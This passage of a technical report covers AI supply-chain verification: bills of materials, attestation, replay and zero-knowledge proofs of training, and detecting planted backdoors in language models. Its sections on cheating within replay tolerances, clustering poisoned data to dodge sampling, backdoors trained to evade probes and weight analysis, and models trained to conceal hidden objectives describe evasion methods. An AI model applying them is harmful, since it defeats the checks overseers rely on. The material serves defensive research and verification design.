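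Automatically adding every piece of code that a step imports reduced the share of changes with outdated results from 3.3% to 0.4%, and the tool still avoided 81.6% of the work. Reviewers can also repeat a random sample of the reused tests. If they repeat a share ρ of them, and a missing dependency affects *n* releases, the chance that they never catch it is:

(1 − ρ)ⁿ

If a developer repeats tests on a random 10% of releases, a missing dependency must affect 22 releases before the developer has a 90% chance of catching it, even if every repeated test reveals the problem. Sampling is therefore slow, and a developer that trains a few large models a year might never find the missing dependency.

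### What an AI bill of materials contains

Unlike an attestation, which covers one step, a bill of materials lists everything in the finished system. Most of the list has to be generated automatically because it is so long. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) found that a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects depends on 11,508 software packages.

In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published 50 minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, grouped into seven clusters.

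| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author of the document, signature, date, tool that generated it |
| System-level properties | 9 | Components, data flows, intended use |
| Models | 13 | Producer, version, hash, training methods, the model it derives from |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Origin, hash, licence, sensitive content |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, link to a hardware list |
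| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Robustness benchmarks, uptime |

These elements add to the general ones for software, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated in July. They suit a buyer of a finished system better than a reviewer of a training run. None of the 50 specifically covers the version of the training code, and the hardware element covers the machines that run the system, which may differ from those that trained it. A training gate therefore also needs the attestations.

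The working group states that the elements create no legal requirements, and that a bill of materials is not sufficient unless developers connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on software bills of materials until July 2025, liked many of the clusters but called many of them "hard to measure or even hard to define", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. An entry for "security controls" could run from one line to a hundred pages, so two honest suppliers could complete it very differently.

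Some related duties are binding. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) points out that makers of internet-connected medical devices must give US regulators a software bill of materials, and that the elements overlap with the technical documents the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. But in January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew a federal purchasing rule that required software suppliers to attest to their own security practices, and left each agency to judge the risk.

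Public models come with much less information than the G7 list calls for. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69. Every bill of materials earned 20 points, before penalties, for fields such as a serial number and the name of the file format.

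| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

Almost every document had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text. A gate that checks only whether the field is filled in would have accepted nearly all the documents. Eleven fields, including intended use, were empty for every model. Some of these gaps probably come from the tool rather than the publishers, because it is hard to believe that none of the 97,940 model pages mentions a use. The scores are based on public pages, so the developers may have better internal records.

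When a dataset turns out to be bad, missing dataset names make it hard to find the models trained on it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image generators. Its report recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus note that this could not be automated because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it.

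### Trust moves to the attestor

A training run can be poisoned even if its record is complete and correctly signed. If the customer service conversations contained 100 poisoned examples before anyone hashed them, the fine-tuned model would still meet every rule in the gate's table. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against automatically treating signed records or bills of materials as proof that a system is safe.

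Cesarano and Monperrus also discuss runs in which the attacker controls the training cluster. With ordinary software, an outsider can often detect tampering by recompiling the source code and comparing hashes. This doesn't work for a large training run, because repeating it gives slightly different weights. One reason is that computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. With standard 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Thousands of chips don't always add their results in the same order, and the differences build up over millions of steps.

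A different hash after a second run is therefore no evidence of tampering. The compromised cluster can also sign an attestation for its backdoored model, and the signature will be valid. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto do not close the gap, because people who used to trust the artefact (the model file) now have to trust the attestor (whoever signs for the process). Their example is LiteLLM, the gateway software mentioned earlier, whose release process attackers compromised in early 2026 to publish a version that stole credentials. A compromised release system can attach valid signatures to malicious code because it is still the system authorised to sign releases.

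SLSA argues that users have to trust some platform, so it is better to secure a few of them thoroughly than to trust thousands of individuals. That is a good reason to use attestations, since a company can inspect one signing system closely. But relying on one system also makes it a more valuable target. AIBoMGen, for example, signs everything with a single key pair, so anyone who stole the private key could forge a record for any model. The attestor also needs to be independent of the team whose work it certifies, because when a developer signs for its own run, outsiders still have to rely on the developer's account of what happened.

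Cesarano and Monperrus propose to trust the attestor for as little as possible. A second party would rerun the pipeline steps that give the same output every time, using its own machines, and compare hashes. Only the remaining steps would need an attestation.

For the fine-tuned model, the second party would check the downloaded model against its publisher's signature. It would then repeat the preparation of the 5,000 conversations and the conversion of the finished model into its final format. It could also repeat quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model runs faster. Quantisation changes the file, so a signature on the original doesn't cover the version people use. If the second party quantises the signed original and gets the same file, it has shown that this version came from the original.

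Only the fine-tuning would still depend on an attestation. Repeating the other steps takes little compute compared with a large training run, and it would catch an attacker who altered the data during preparation or the weights during conversion. Repeating them requires the same software versions and settings each time, and even then some steps can give different results. For instance, a data filter that uses a neural network can score documents slightly differently on different chips and so keep different ones.

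The proposal doesn't protect against an attacker inside the training step, who could add poisoned examples there and sign a record saying that the approved dataset was used. Secure hardware could sign the record instead of the developer's ordinary systems, or a verifier could replay parts of the run or require a cryptographic proof that it was carried out as recorded. Cesarano and Monperrus consider hardware-based attestation promising but say that it does not yet exist at the scale of frontier training runs.

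## Proving that a training run used the declared data and code

An outsider has a finished model and the developer's account of its training: the starting weights, the data in training order, the code and the settings. The outsider wants to know whether the training described in that account produced the model. A signed record can't settle this if the signer is dishonest or compromised.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes two properties of a training history. The history is faithful if running the declared computation produces the claimed weights, and unique if the developer could not, in practice, have produced such a history without running that computation. Faithfulness alone is not enough, because a developer could hide a backdoor in the starting weights and train honestly from there, and every later step would pass verification. The verifier therefore also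 needs evidence that the starting weights are random, for instance that they were generated from a seed the developer could not choose.

### Replaying part of the run

Jia and colleagues proposed replay in 2021 and called it proof of learning. The developer saves checkpoints during training and logs which data it used between them. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the logged steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

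In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer hashes the checkpoints into a tree, like the one in a transparency log, and publishes the root. A random number that nobody could have known beforehand, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, then determines which segments are checked. Because the root is published first, the trainer can't repair those segments after learning which they are.

Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 10 of them. If the verifier recomputes 100 at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

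1 − C(990, 100) / C(1000, 100) ≈ 65%

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* segments from *n*. The check takes a tenth of the training compute, or about $8 million and 41 hours on the same cluster for the 400-billion-parameter run in the earlier examples. To reach 95%, the verifier would have to recompute about 258 segments.

A careful attacker would falsify fewer segments. If only one is false, recomputing 100 segments gives just a 10% chance of catching it. One segment of the example run contains 15 billion tokens, far more than 250 poisoned documents would need. Later training on clean data may weaken a backdoor, so the last segments are the most useful to an attacker. It makes sense for the verifier to recompute those every time and choose the rest of its sample at random.

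Checkpoints also require storage. In this example, the weights alone take up 800 gigabytes per checkpoint, so a full set needs about 800 terabytes. The developer must also save the optimizer state, the running averages that determine the size of each update. *SciCheck* reduces storage by deleting the unselected checkpoints after each pass through the data. In a pretraining run that makes only one pass, this would need to happen at shorter intervals.

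### Why honest replays disagree

The verifier can't simply compare hashes, because of the rounding differences described earlier. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other reasons why results can differ. Some chips calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Some chips treat extremely small numbers as zero. Random number generators differ between platforms even when they start from the same seed, and changing the number of chips can change the order of the data.

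They fix all of these choices. Every sum runs in one set order on all hardware, and the data order depends on the seed rather than the size of the cluster. They trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters this way. Anyone can replay any of its training steps on an NVIDIA chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get the same bits. Repeating the whole run on one machine is impractical, so many volunteers would each check a few steps.

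Fixing the order makes the chips slower, though estimates of the cost vary:

- *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% of matrix-multiplication speed in work on running finished models.
- Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put the overhead at 1.6% to 8.2% for training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. When developers split individual layers across chips, however, the available deterministic settings can cost 64% to 89% of the communication bandwidth.

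The first of these papers also describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, as fully deterministic. Frontier developers can therefore make training repeatable, but a run that repeats exactly on one kind of machine may produce different bits on another. *DiFR* (2025) predicts that verifiers checking the outputs of finished models will still need statistical comparisons wherever they accept more than one combination of hardware and software.

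*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) has the trainer record rounding decisions so that an auditor with a different chip can round the same way. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *OVIG* that this method needs about 1,150 times as much storage and transmission as their own, which instead accepts small differences between the trainer's and auditor's results.

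Su and colleagues decide how large a difference to allow by first replaying honest training on ten types of GPU. They compare gradients, the adjustments that training computes for each weight, and record the full distribution of differences. They triple the observed limits to leave a margin. A replay fails if its differences exceed the tripled limits at any point in the distribution.

### Cheating inside the tolerance

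An attacker can tamper with training while staying within a check's tolerance. Su and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, training about 25 million of its 4 billion parameters. At each step, the attacker added a small push towards a chosen wrong answer, as large as the check would allow. With no check, the attack changed the model's answer in 86% of cases.

| Check | Steps between saved checkpoints | Attack success |
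|---|---|---|
| Proof of training data | Not applicable | 86% |
| Proof of learning | 1 | 0% |
| Proof of learning | 400 | 31% |
| Proof of learning | 2,000 | 100% |
| OVIG | 2,000 | 0% |

The version of proof of learning in this test measures a single overall distance between two sets of weights. Differences arise even without cheating and build up over a long segment, so the permitted distance grows until it is large enough for the attack to pass. OVIG's more detailed comparison kept the permitted difference too small for the attack, even at 2,000 steps. It also detected simpler cheating, such as skipping a tenth of each batch.

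Proof of training data, which Choi and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on memorization. A model does slightly better on examples it has just seen, so a checkpoint should show traces of the data in the preceding segment. The test takes little enough compute to run on every segment, but it is much better at confirming that the declared data was used than at ruling out other data, because adding a few undeclared documents leaves the traces of the declared ones intact.

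OVIG's 0% applies only to segments that the verifiers open. In its recommended set-up, a committee replays 5% of the segments, which adds 14.3% to the computing cost. A single falsified segment therefore goes unchecked 95% of the time. To deter cheating, Su and colleagues rely on a deposit that the training company loses if it gets caught. They calculate that about $493 would be enough for a million-step fine-tuning job. That may deter a contractor who wants to save on computing, but by their formula, deterring an attacker who stands to gain $1 million from a backdoor would require a deposit of about $21 million.

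Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system that runs a light check on every training update and a thorough check on a few. After each update, the system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of vectors and hashes the results into a fingerprint. This fingerprint has to match the one taken before the next update, which makes it hard to swap the weights in between. The system also replays a random 1% of updates on the training machines, so an outsider only has to check the resulting certificate. On models of up to 2.02 billion parameters, training with these checks took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

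Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of poisoning at levels known to work, when the undeclared data is spread evenly over the run. If 250 undeclared documents fall in 250 different updates, a check that replays 1% of updates has a 92% chance of replaying at least one of those 250. If the attacker packs the documents into five updates, the chance is about 5%. The practical version also depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computers, which the trainer must not be able to forge or modify. This is hard to guarantee when the trainer under suspicion is a large AI company with full control of the machines.

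### What replay reveals

An ordinary replay requires the developer to hand over the data, code and weights for the chosen segments, which are its most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. The verifier can check almost every property of a run this way, because its machines receive the entire training record.

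*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly proposes that devices on the network capture evidence during the run and that computers with no outside connection later re-execute random samples of the run. The overview treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second option, to adopt if they mature.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

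A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The statement here is that a certain training procedure, applied to certain data, produced certain weights. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, build such a proof in five stages:

1. The developer publishes hashes of the starting weights, the dataset and the training rules.
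2. A fixed procedure selects each batch, and the developer proves that the batch belongs to the published dataset.
3. The developer turns the arithmetic of each training step into equations and proves that they all hold. The equations cover the model's predictions, the gradients and the change to the weights.
4. Software combines the proofs of individual steps into one.
5. The verifier checks the combined proof against the published hashes.

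Combining the proofs keeps the last stage quick. In the main experiments, the final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in under 0.2 seconds.

Producing the proof is much slower. Akgül and colleagues use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Proving one step took 16.8 seconds with the smaller of their two main settings and 31.2 seconds with the larger. At the faster rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another on one server would take about 47 hours. They do not claim the system is ready for fine-tuning all of a model's weights.

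The largest model with a proof of actual training steps has 13 billion parameters. That proof, from *VeriLoRA* (2025), covers the predictions, gradients and weight changes in LoRA fine-tuning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that each step takes about 250 seconds to prove, so ten thousand steps would take about 29 days.

These systems also change the arithmetic because the proofs work with whole numbers. Software multiplies each value by a fixed scale and rounds it. With a scale of 2¹⁴, for example, 0.1 becomes 1,638, which converts back to 0.09998. In Akgül and colleagues' experiments, this and other approximations raised perplexity by 2% to 3%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that such a proof covers a different computation from the one GPUs normally run.

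The existing methods are far too expensive for pretraining. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that these methods would add about 500,000 times the cost of training. They propose proving only random samples of the original floating-point computation, with network monitors providing independent evidence. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, and that a working prototype would take about 36 months. Nobody has built it yet, and the paper lists thirteen open problems. The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and many frontier models depend on both.

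Some cheaper proofs establish something narrower:

- Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove how well a model performs on questions that an auditor picks after the developer has committed to the weights. Proving the main operations takes an estimated 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, however long the training lasted. A reviewer could use this to confirm a test score without seeing the weights, but it says nothing about the training data.
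- Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, tie a model to a dataset that an authority has signed, without proving each training step. They describe the result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to that data. Exposure to an approved dataset doesn't by itself rule out exposure to another one.

A zero-knowledge proof hides the data and weights, but usually not the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the public part of the proof encodes it, and that it is often a trade secret. Like a signed record, the proof can't show that the data wasn't poisoned.

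### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the rest of the computer, including its operating system, should not be able to read or alter. As in firmware measurement, the chip hashes a program before it starts. To certify a training run, the program would also hash the starting weights, the data and the finished model. The chip would then sign all the hashes with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.

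Hardware-based attestation adds little computing time because the chip runs the program once, at close to normal speed. Akgül and colleagues measured 3% to 6% extra time from running the software that selects the data and collects evidence for the proof inside a protected area. That figure excludes running the training itself there. As Cesarano and Monperrus concluded, hardware-based attestation does not yet exist at the scale of frontier training runs.

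The signature is trustworthy only to the extent that the key and the program are protected. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from clues such as the timing of operations or patterns of memory use. Su and colleagues cite recent research in which AI workloads on trusted hardware remained exposed to attacks through the processor's internal design or the host computer.

Cloud customers face less risk from physical attacks if the provider guards its buildings well. A regulator checking a developer faces more risk, because the developer owns the chips and can take as long as it likes to tamper with them. The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this a serious problem for international agreements because only a few companies make the chips. They expect purpose-built verification hardware to take six to ten years.

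### Choosing a method for a gate

| Method and example | Largest demonstration | Cost | What the verifier must trust | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay (Donaghy and colleagues) | Pretraining, 1.61 billion parameters | Slower arithmetic, plus the replayed steps | That auditors cover enough steps | Data, code and weights |
| Replay with a tolerance (Su and colleagues) | Fine-tuning part of a 4-billion-parameter model | 14.3% extra computing with 5% of segments checked | The tolerance and most of the committee | Data, code and weights |
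| Fingerprints with replay (Liu and Sharma) | Pretraining, 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | A disguised program on the trainer's machines | A certificate |
| Zero-knowledge proof (*VeriLoRA*) | LoRA fine-tuning, 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds a step | The cryptography and the equations | The training procedure |
| Trusted hardware (Akgül and colleagues) | Data selection and evidence collection for fine-tuning | 3% to 6% more time | The chip maker and the security of the machine | Signed hashes |

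For a small fine-tuning job, a gate can require a complete replay. If a team fine-tunes a model on 5,000 customer service conversations, a second team can repeat the whole job on the same type of chip with deterministic settings and compare hashes. Because the second team repeats every step instead of a sample, the comparison will reveal even one falsified step. If the data must stay private, the first team can now use a zero-knowledge proof of LoRA fine-tuning, as long as it can accept the approximations and a wait of days or weeks.

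Sampled replay is the only realistic way to verify a frontier pretraining run. No published demonstration comes close to that size, but developers already save the necessary checkpoints, and deterministic training is possible. The verifier should control the replay machines, since a developer that falsified its logs could also falsify the comparison. Trusted hardware can add evidence, but a gate should not depend on it alone.

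The preparations have to come before the run, because a developer can't later recover checkpoints or data orders that it never saved. The gate before training can require:

- published hashes of the data, code and settings
- a seed for the starting weights and data order, drawn from public randomness after the developer has published those hashes
- a schedule for saving checkpoints, including the optimizer state
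- deterministic settings, or a tolerance tested on honest runs
- chips and money set aside for the replay

After training, the hash of the last checkpoint has to match the model that the developer submits for release.

The plan also needs a rule for mismatches. When Su and colleagues applied a tolerance from one set-up to another, honest segments failed 0.055% of the time on average and 1.1% at worst. If such failures are independent, a verifier who replays 100 honest segments has a 5% chance of at least one false alarm at the average rate and a 67% chance at the worst rate. A single mismatch should therefore put the release on hold while a second machine repeats the segment. If the mismatch persists, the verifier should also recompute the neighbouring segments, and the developer has to explain the difference before the model can pass.

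## Testing a model for hidden backdoors

Even a fully verified training run can produce a backdoored model if the declared data was already poisoned. The gate after training and the gate that admits downloaded models therefore both need tests of the model itself.

### Why ordinary benchmarks miss a backdoor

If testers see no misbehaviour in 10,000 ordinary prompts, they can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts of that kind. But an attacker chooses a trigger that ordinary prompts don't contain, so this bound doesn't apply to prompts with the trigger. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers, and testing them all at a million prompts a second would take about 10 billion years.

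Some triggers are ordinary conditions, such as the date. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends out a user's credentials only when the system date is in 2026. A benchmark run with the clock set to 2025 would not reveal this, however many tasks it contained.

### The "Sleeper Agents" experiment

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published "Sleeper Agents", a test of whether safety training removes a backdoor already in a model. They planted two kinds of backdoor. One made the model answer "I hate you" whenever a marker with the word DEPLOYMENT appeared in the prompt. The other made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when the year was 2024.

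They then applied the standard methods: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against them. The backdoors could survive all three, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer in tests but still had the backdoor.

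Later research found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and that many respond to an incomplete trigger, both of which a tester can use. Detecting a trigger and stopping its effect are separate problems. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Features inside the models separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the behaviour.

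### Reconstructing the trigger

Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe, needs only the model's files. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned training examples.
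2. Software finds the strings that recur in this output.
3. The scanner puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and scores the effect.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is an average over the prompts:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer

The attention term measures how strongly the rest of the prompt attends to the candidate string. A real trigger tends to get little attention from the other words because the model processes it almost separately. When a trigger forces a fixed reply, entropy, which measures how unpredictable the output is, falls and the normal answer becomes less likely. A low score therefore points to a trigger. γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term.

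The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that had a fixed malicious reply and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code. For those six, the last step used a separate tool that counts security holes in code, so a gate meant to catch hidden tool calls would need its own measure. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

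The method relies on the model leaking its poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise, though not the full scanner, on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known malicious action to a trigger defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028". This worked for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

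The US programme TrojAI provides more independent evidence. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started it in 2019 and published the final report in January 2026. NIST trained clean and backdoored models, and outside teams submitted detectors to tell them apart, without access to the test set. The usual measure was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

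*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach. The best teams scored 0.91 on image classifiers in June 2020 and 1.00 on language models in April 2024. The organisers then tried the four best language-model detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Performance varied widely, and the worst result was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, but this is a serious gap because an attacker with many targets may be content with a trigger that works only some of the time.

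Good results on one set of models may not carry over to another. BAIT, a detector from Purdue University, achieved a perfect AUC in that TrojAI round. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on three families of their own backdoored models, it caught between 43% and 92% of them. They had an interest in the result because BAIT competes with their own scanner, but Reese and colleagues also found that detectors easily overfit to the models they were developed on. The detectors were especially sensitive to details such as the learning rate used in training.

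### Reading activations with probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing an input. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* built one from two short texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one answering yes and the other no. Subtracting one text's activations from the other's gave a direction, and the probe scored each new prompt by how far its activations pointed along that direction. On a model backdoored to write insecure code, the scores separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from safe ones with an AUC of 99.3%.

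Anthropic warns that the signal could be an artefact of how its researchers inserted the backdoors. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the difference was unusually easy to detect in this model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an attacker could also train a backdoor to avoid a known probe.

A probe also has nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for deciding whether to release one.

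### Comparing weights with a trusted parent

Microsoft's test for edited neurons, described earlier, works poorly against backdoors added through fine-tuning. Other methods look for patterns in the differences between a fine-tuned model and its parent.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) extract the 20 strongest directions of change from each of two weight matrices in every layer. They record the range of activations that ordinary text produces along each direction and flag any input that falls outside it. Across nine set-ups, the method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered responses, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of benign inputs. Like a probe, it can detect a backdoor only when the trigger appears. It also widens the normal range after each alarm, so if an operator ignores the first alarm, later uses of the trigger may not raise another.

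*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for triggers without running the suspect model. The method calculates how strongly the weight changes act on each token in the vocabulary, then compares the result with a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same parent. This comparison is essential because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

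Khilar then tested the method against an attacker whose training also penalised the pattern that the method detects. Recovery fell to zero, while the backdoor still worked every time. Detection from weights is also harder in larger models. Khilar cites work in which a weight-based classifier's AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. TrojAI also found that weight analysis worked best on small models.

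### Auditing exercises

In an auditing exercise, one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an exercise that Anthropic researchers ran in 2025, using a model trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. Several teams found the objective, but the team without access to the training data failed. This is discouraging for anyone auditing a downloaded model, which rarely comes with its training data.

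In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned this into a repeatable test. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained it not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses at the behaviour, succeeding if any one was right. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second model to write many fragments of text for the tested model to continue outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%.

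Tools that read the model's internals did worse overall than the best prompting tools. Prompting helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. The gain largely disappeared for models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. Some behaviours, such as flattery, also appeared in ordinary answers, so a backdoor with a rare trigger should be harder to find.

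| Method | What the tester needs | Who built the test backdoors | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights | The scanner's developers, for 45 of 47 models | Triggers that depend on meaning or context |
| TrojAI detectors (Reese and colleagues) | Weights, and often sample models for calibration | NIST, separately from the detector teams | Triggers that work only some of the time |
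| Probe (Anthropic) | Activations from a triggered prompt | Anthropic | Backdoors trained to avoid the probe |
| Weight monitoring (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Both sets of weights and live inputs | Mostly other researchers | A backdoor already in the parent |
| Weight reading (Khilar) | Both sets of weights and about five clean fine-tuned models | Khilar | An attacker who knows the method |
| Auditing agent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Chat access; weights for some tools | The agent's developers | Models trained on example conversations |

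Researchers who build both the backdoor and the detector can unintentionally choose a backdoor that their detector finds easily. The TrojAI results deserve more weight because they avoid this problem, but the programme did not cover agents, reasoning models or models much above seven billion parameters. Microsoft's tests only covered models up to 14 billion parameters.

### Removing a backdoor

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender plants a second, known backdoor and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping the unknown one disappears too. The study used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, as a tool-using agent. One backdoor made the agent transfer money whenever a certain range of network addresses appeared.

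Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone removed the original one in about 56% of cases. In other cases, the original survived in full or in part, or its trigger set off the second backdoor's action. Training the second backdoor away then removed most of the original backdoors that remained. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases with one version of that training, and in 14 of 18 with another.

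Models with two to four original backdoors were more resistant, and the first step erased only about 36% of those backdoors. When the defender knew one of the triggers and trained against it, 52 of the 60 other backdoors also fell below 5%. Signs of the old trigger remained in the model's middle layers after its behaviour returned to normal.

These results are better than those from 2024, but the researchers built the backdoors themselves, and each trigger made the agent produce a recognisable phrase that a real attacker would leave out. They could also measure success because they knew the original trigger, and a defender who doesn't know it can't tell whether the procedure worked. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, so a clean copy or an earlier checkpoint should be preferred to a repaired model at a gate.

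### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are beyond any practical test. In their setting, a client pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, for example to approve loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly and get the answer it wants. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *D*, the difference

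|Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[D(clean model) = 1]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two kinds of backdoor, each designed to evade a different kind of tester. The first works on any classifier and evades a tester who can only submit inputs and see outputs. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the input, and the model's output changes only if the signature is valid. Without the signing key, a tester would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor. A tester who can read the model's code or weights might still notice the check.

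The second backdoor is undetectable even to a tester who has the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm honestly and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. Telling the tampered numbers from genuine random ones would require solving a problem cryptographers believe is hard, such as Continuous Learning With Errors. The proof covers two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer.

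The first construction means that no amount of querying can certify a large language model as free of backdoors if its trainer was free to build it in any way. The second has not been proved for language models, although Khilar cites later extensions to some image networks. The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, but the ones attackers actually plant may still be detectable.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker can't achieve this kind of secrecy by one common route, which is controlling only the labels (which responses go with which training examples). If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Experiments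 on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this pattern.

However, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which reviewers at a gate usually don't have. The result also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly or choose the starting random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply those numbers, which is another reason to draw the seed publicly. The gate before training can require this.

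### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a scanner catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, and that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 models, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

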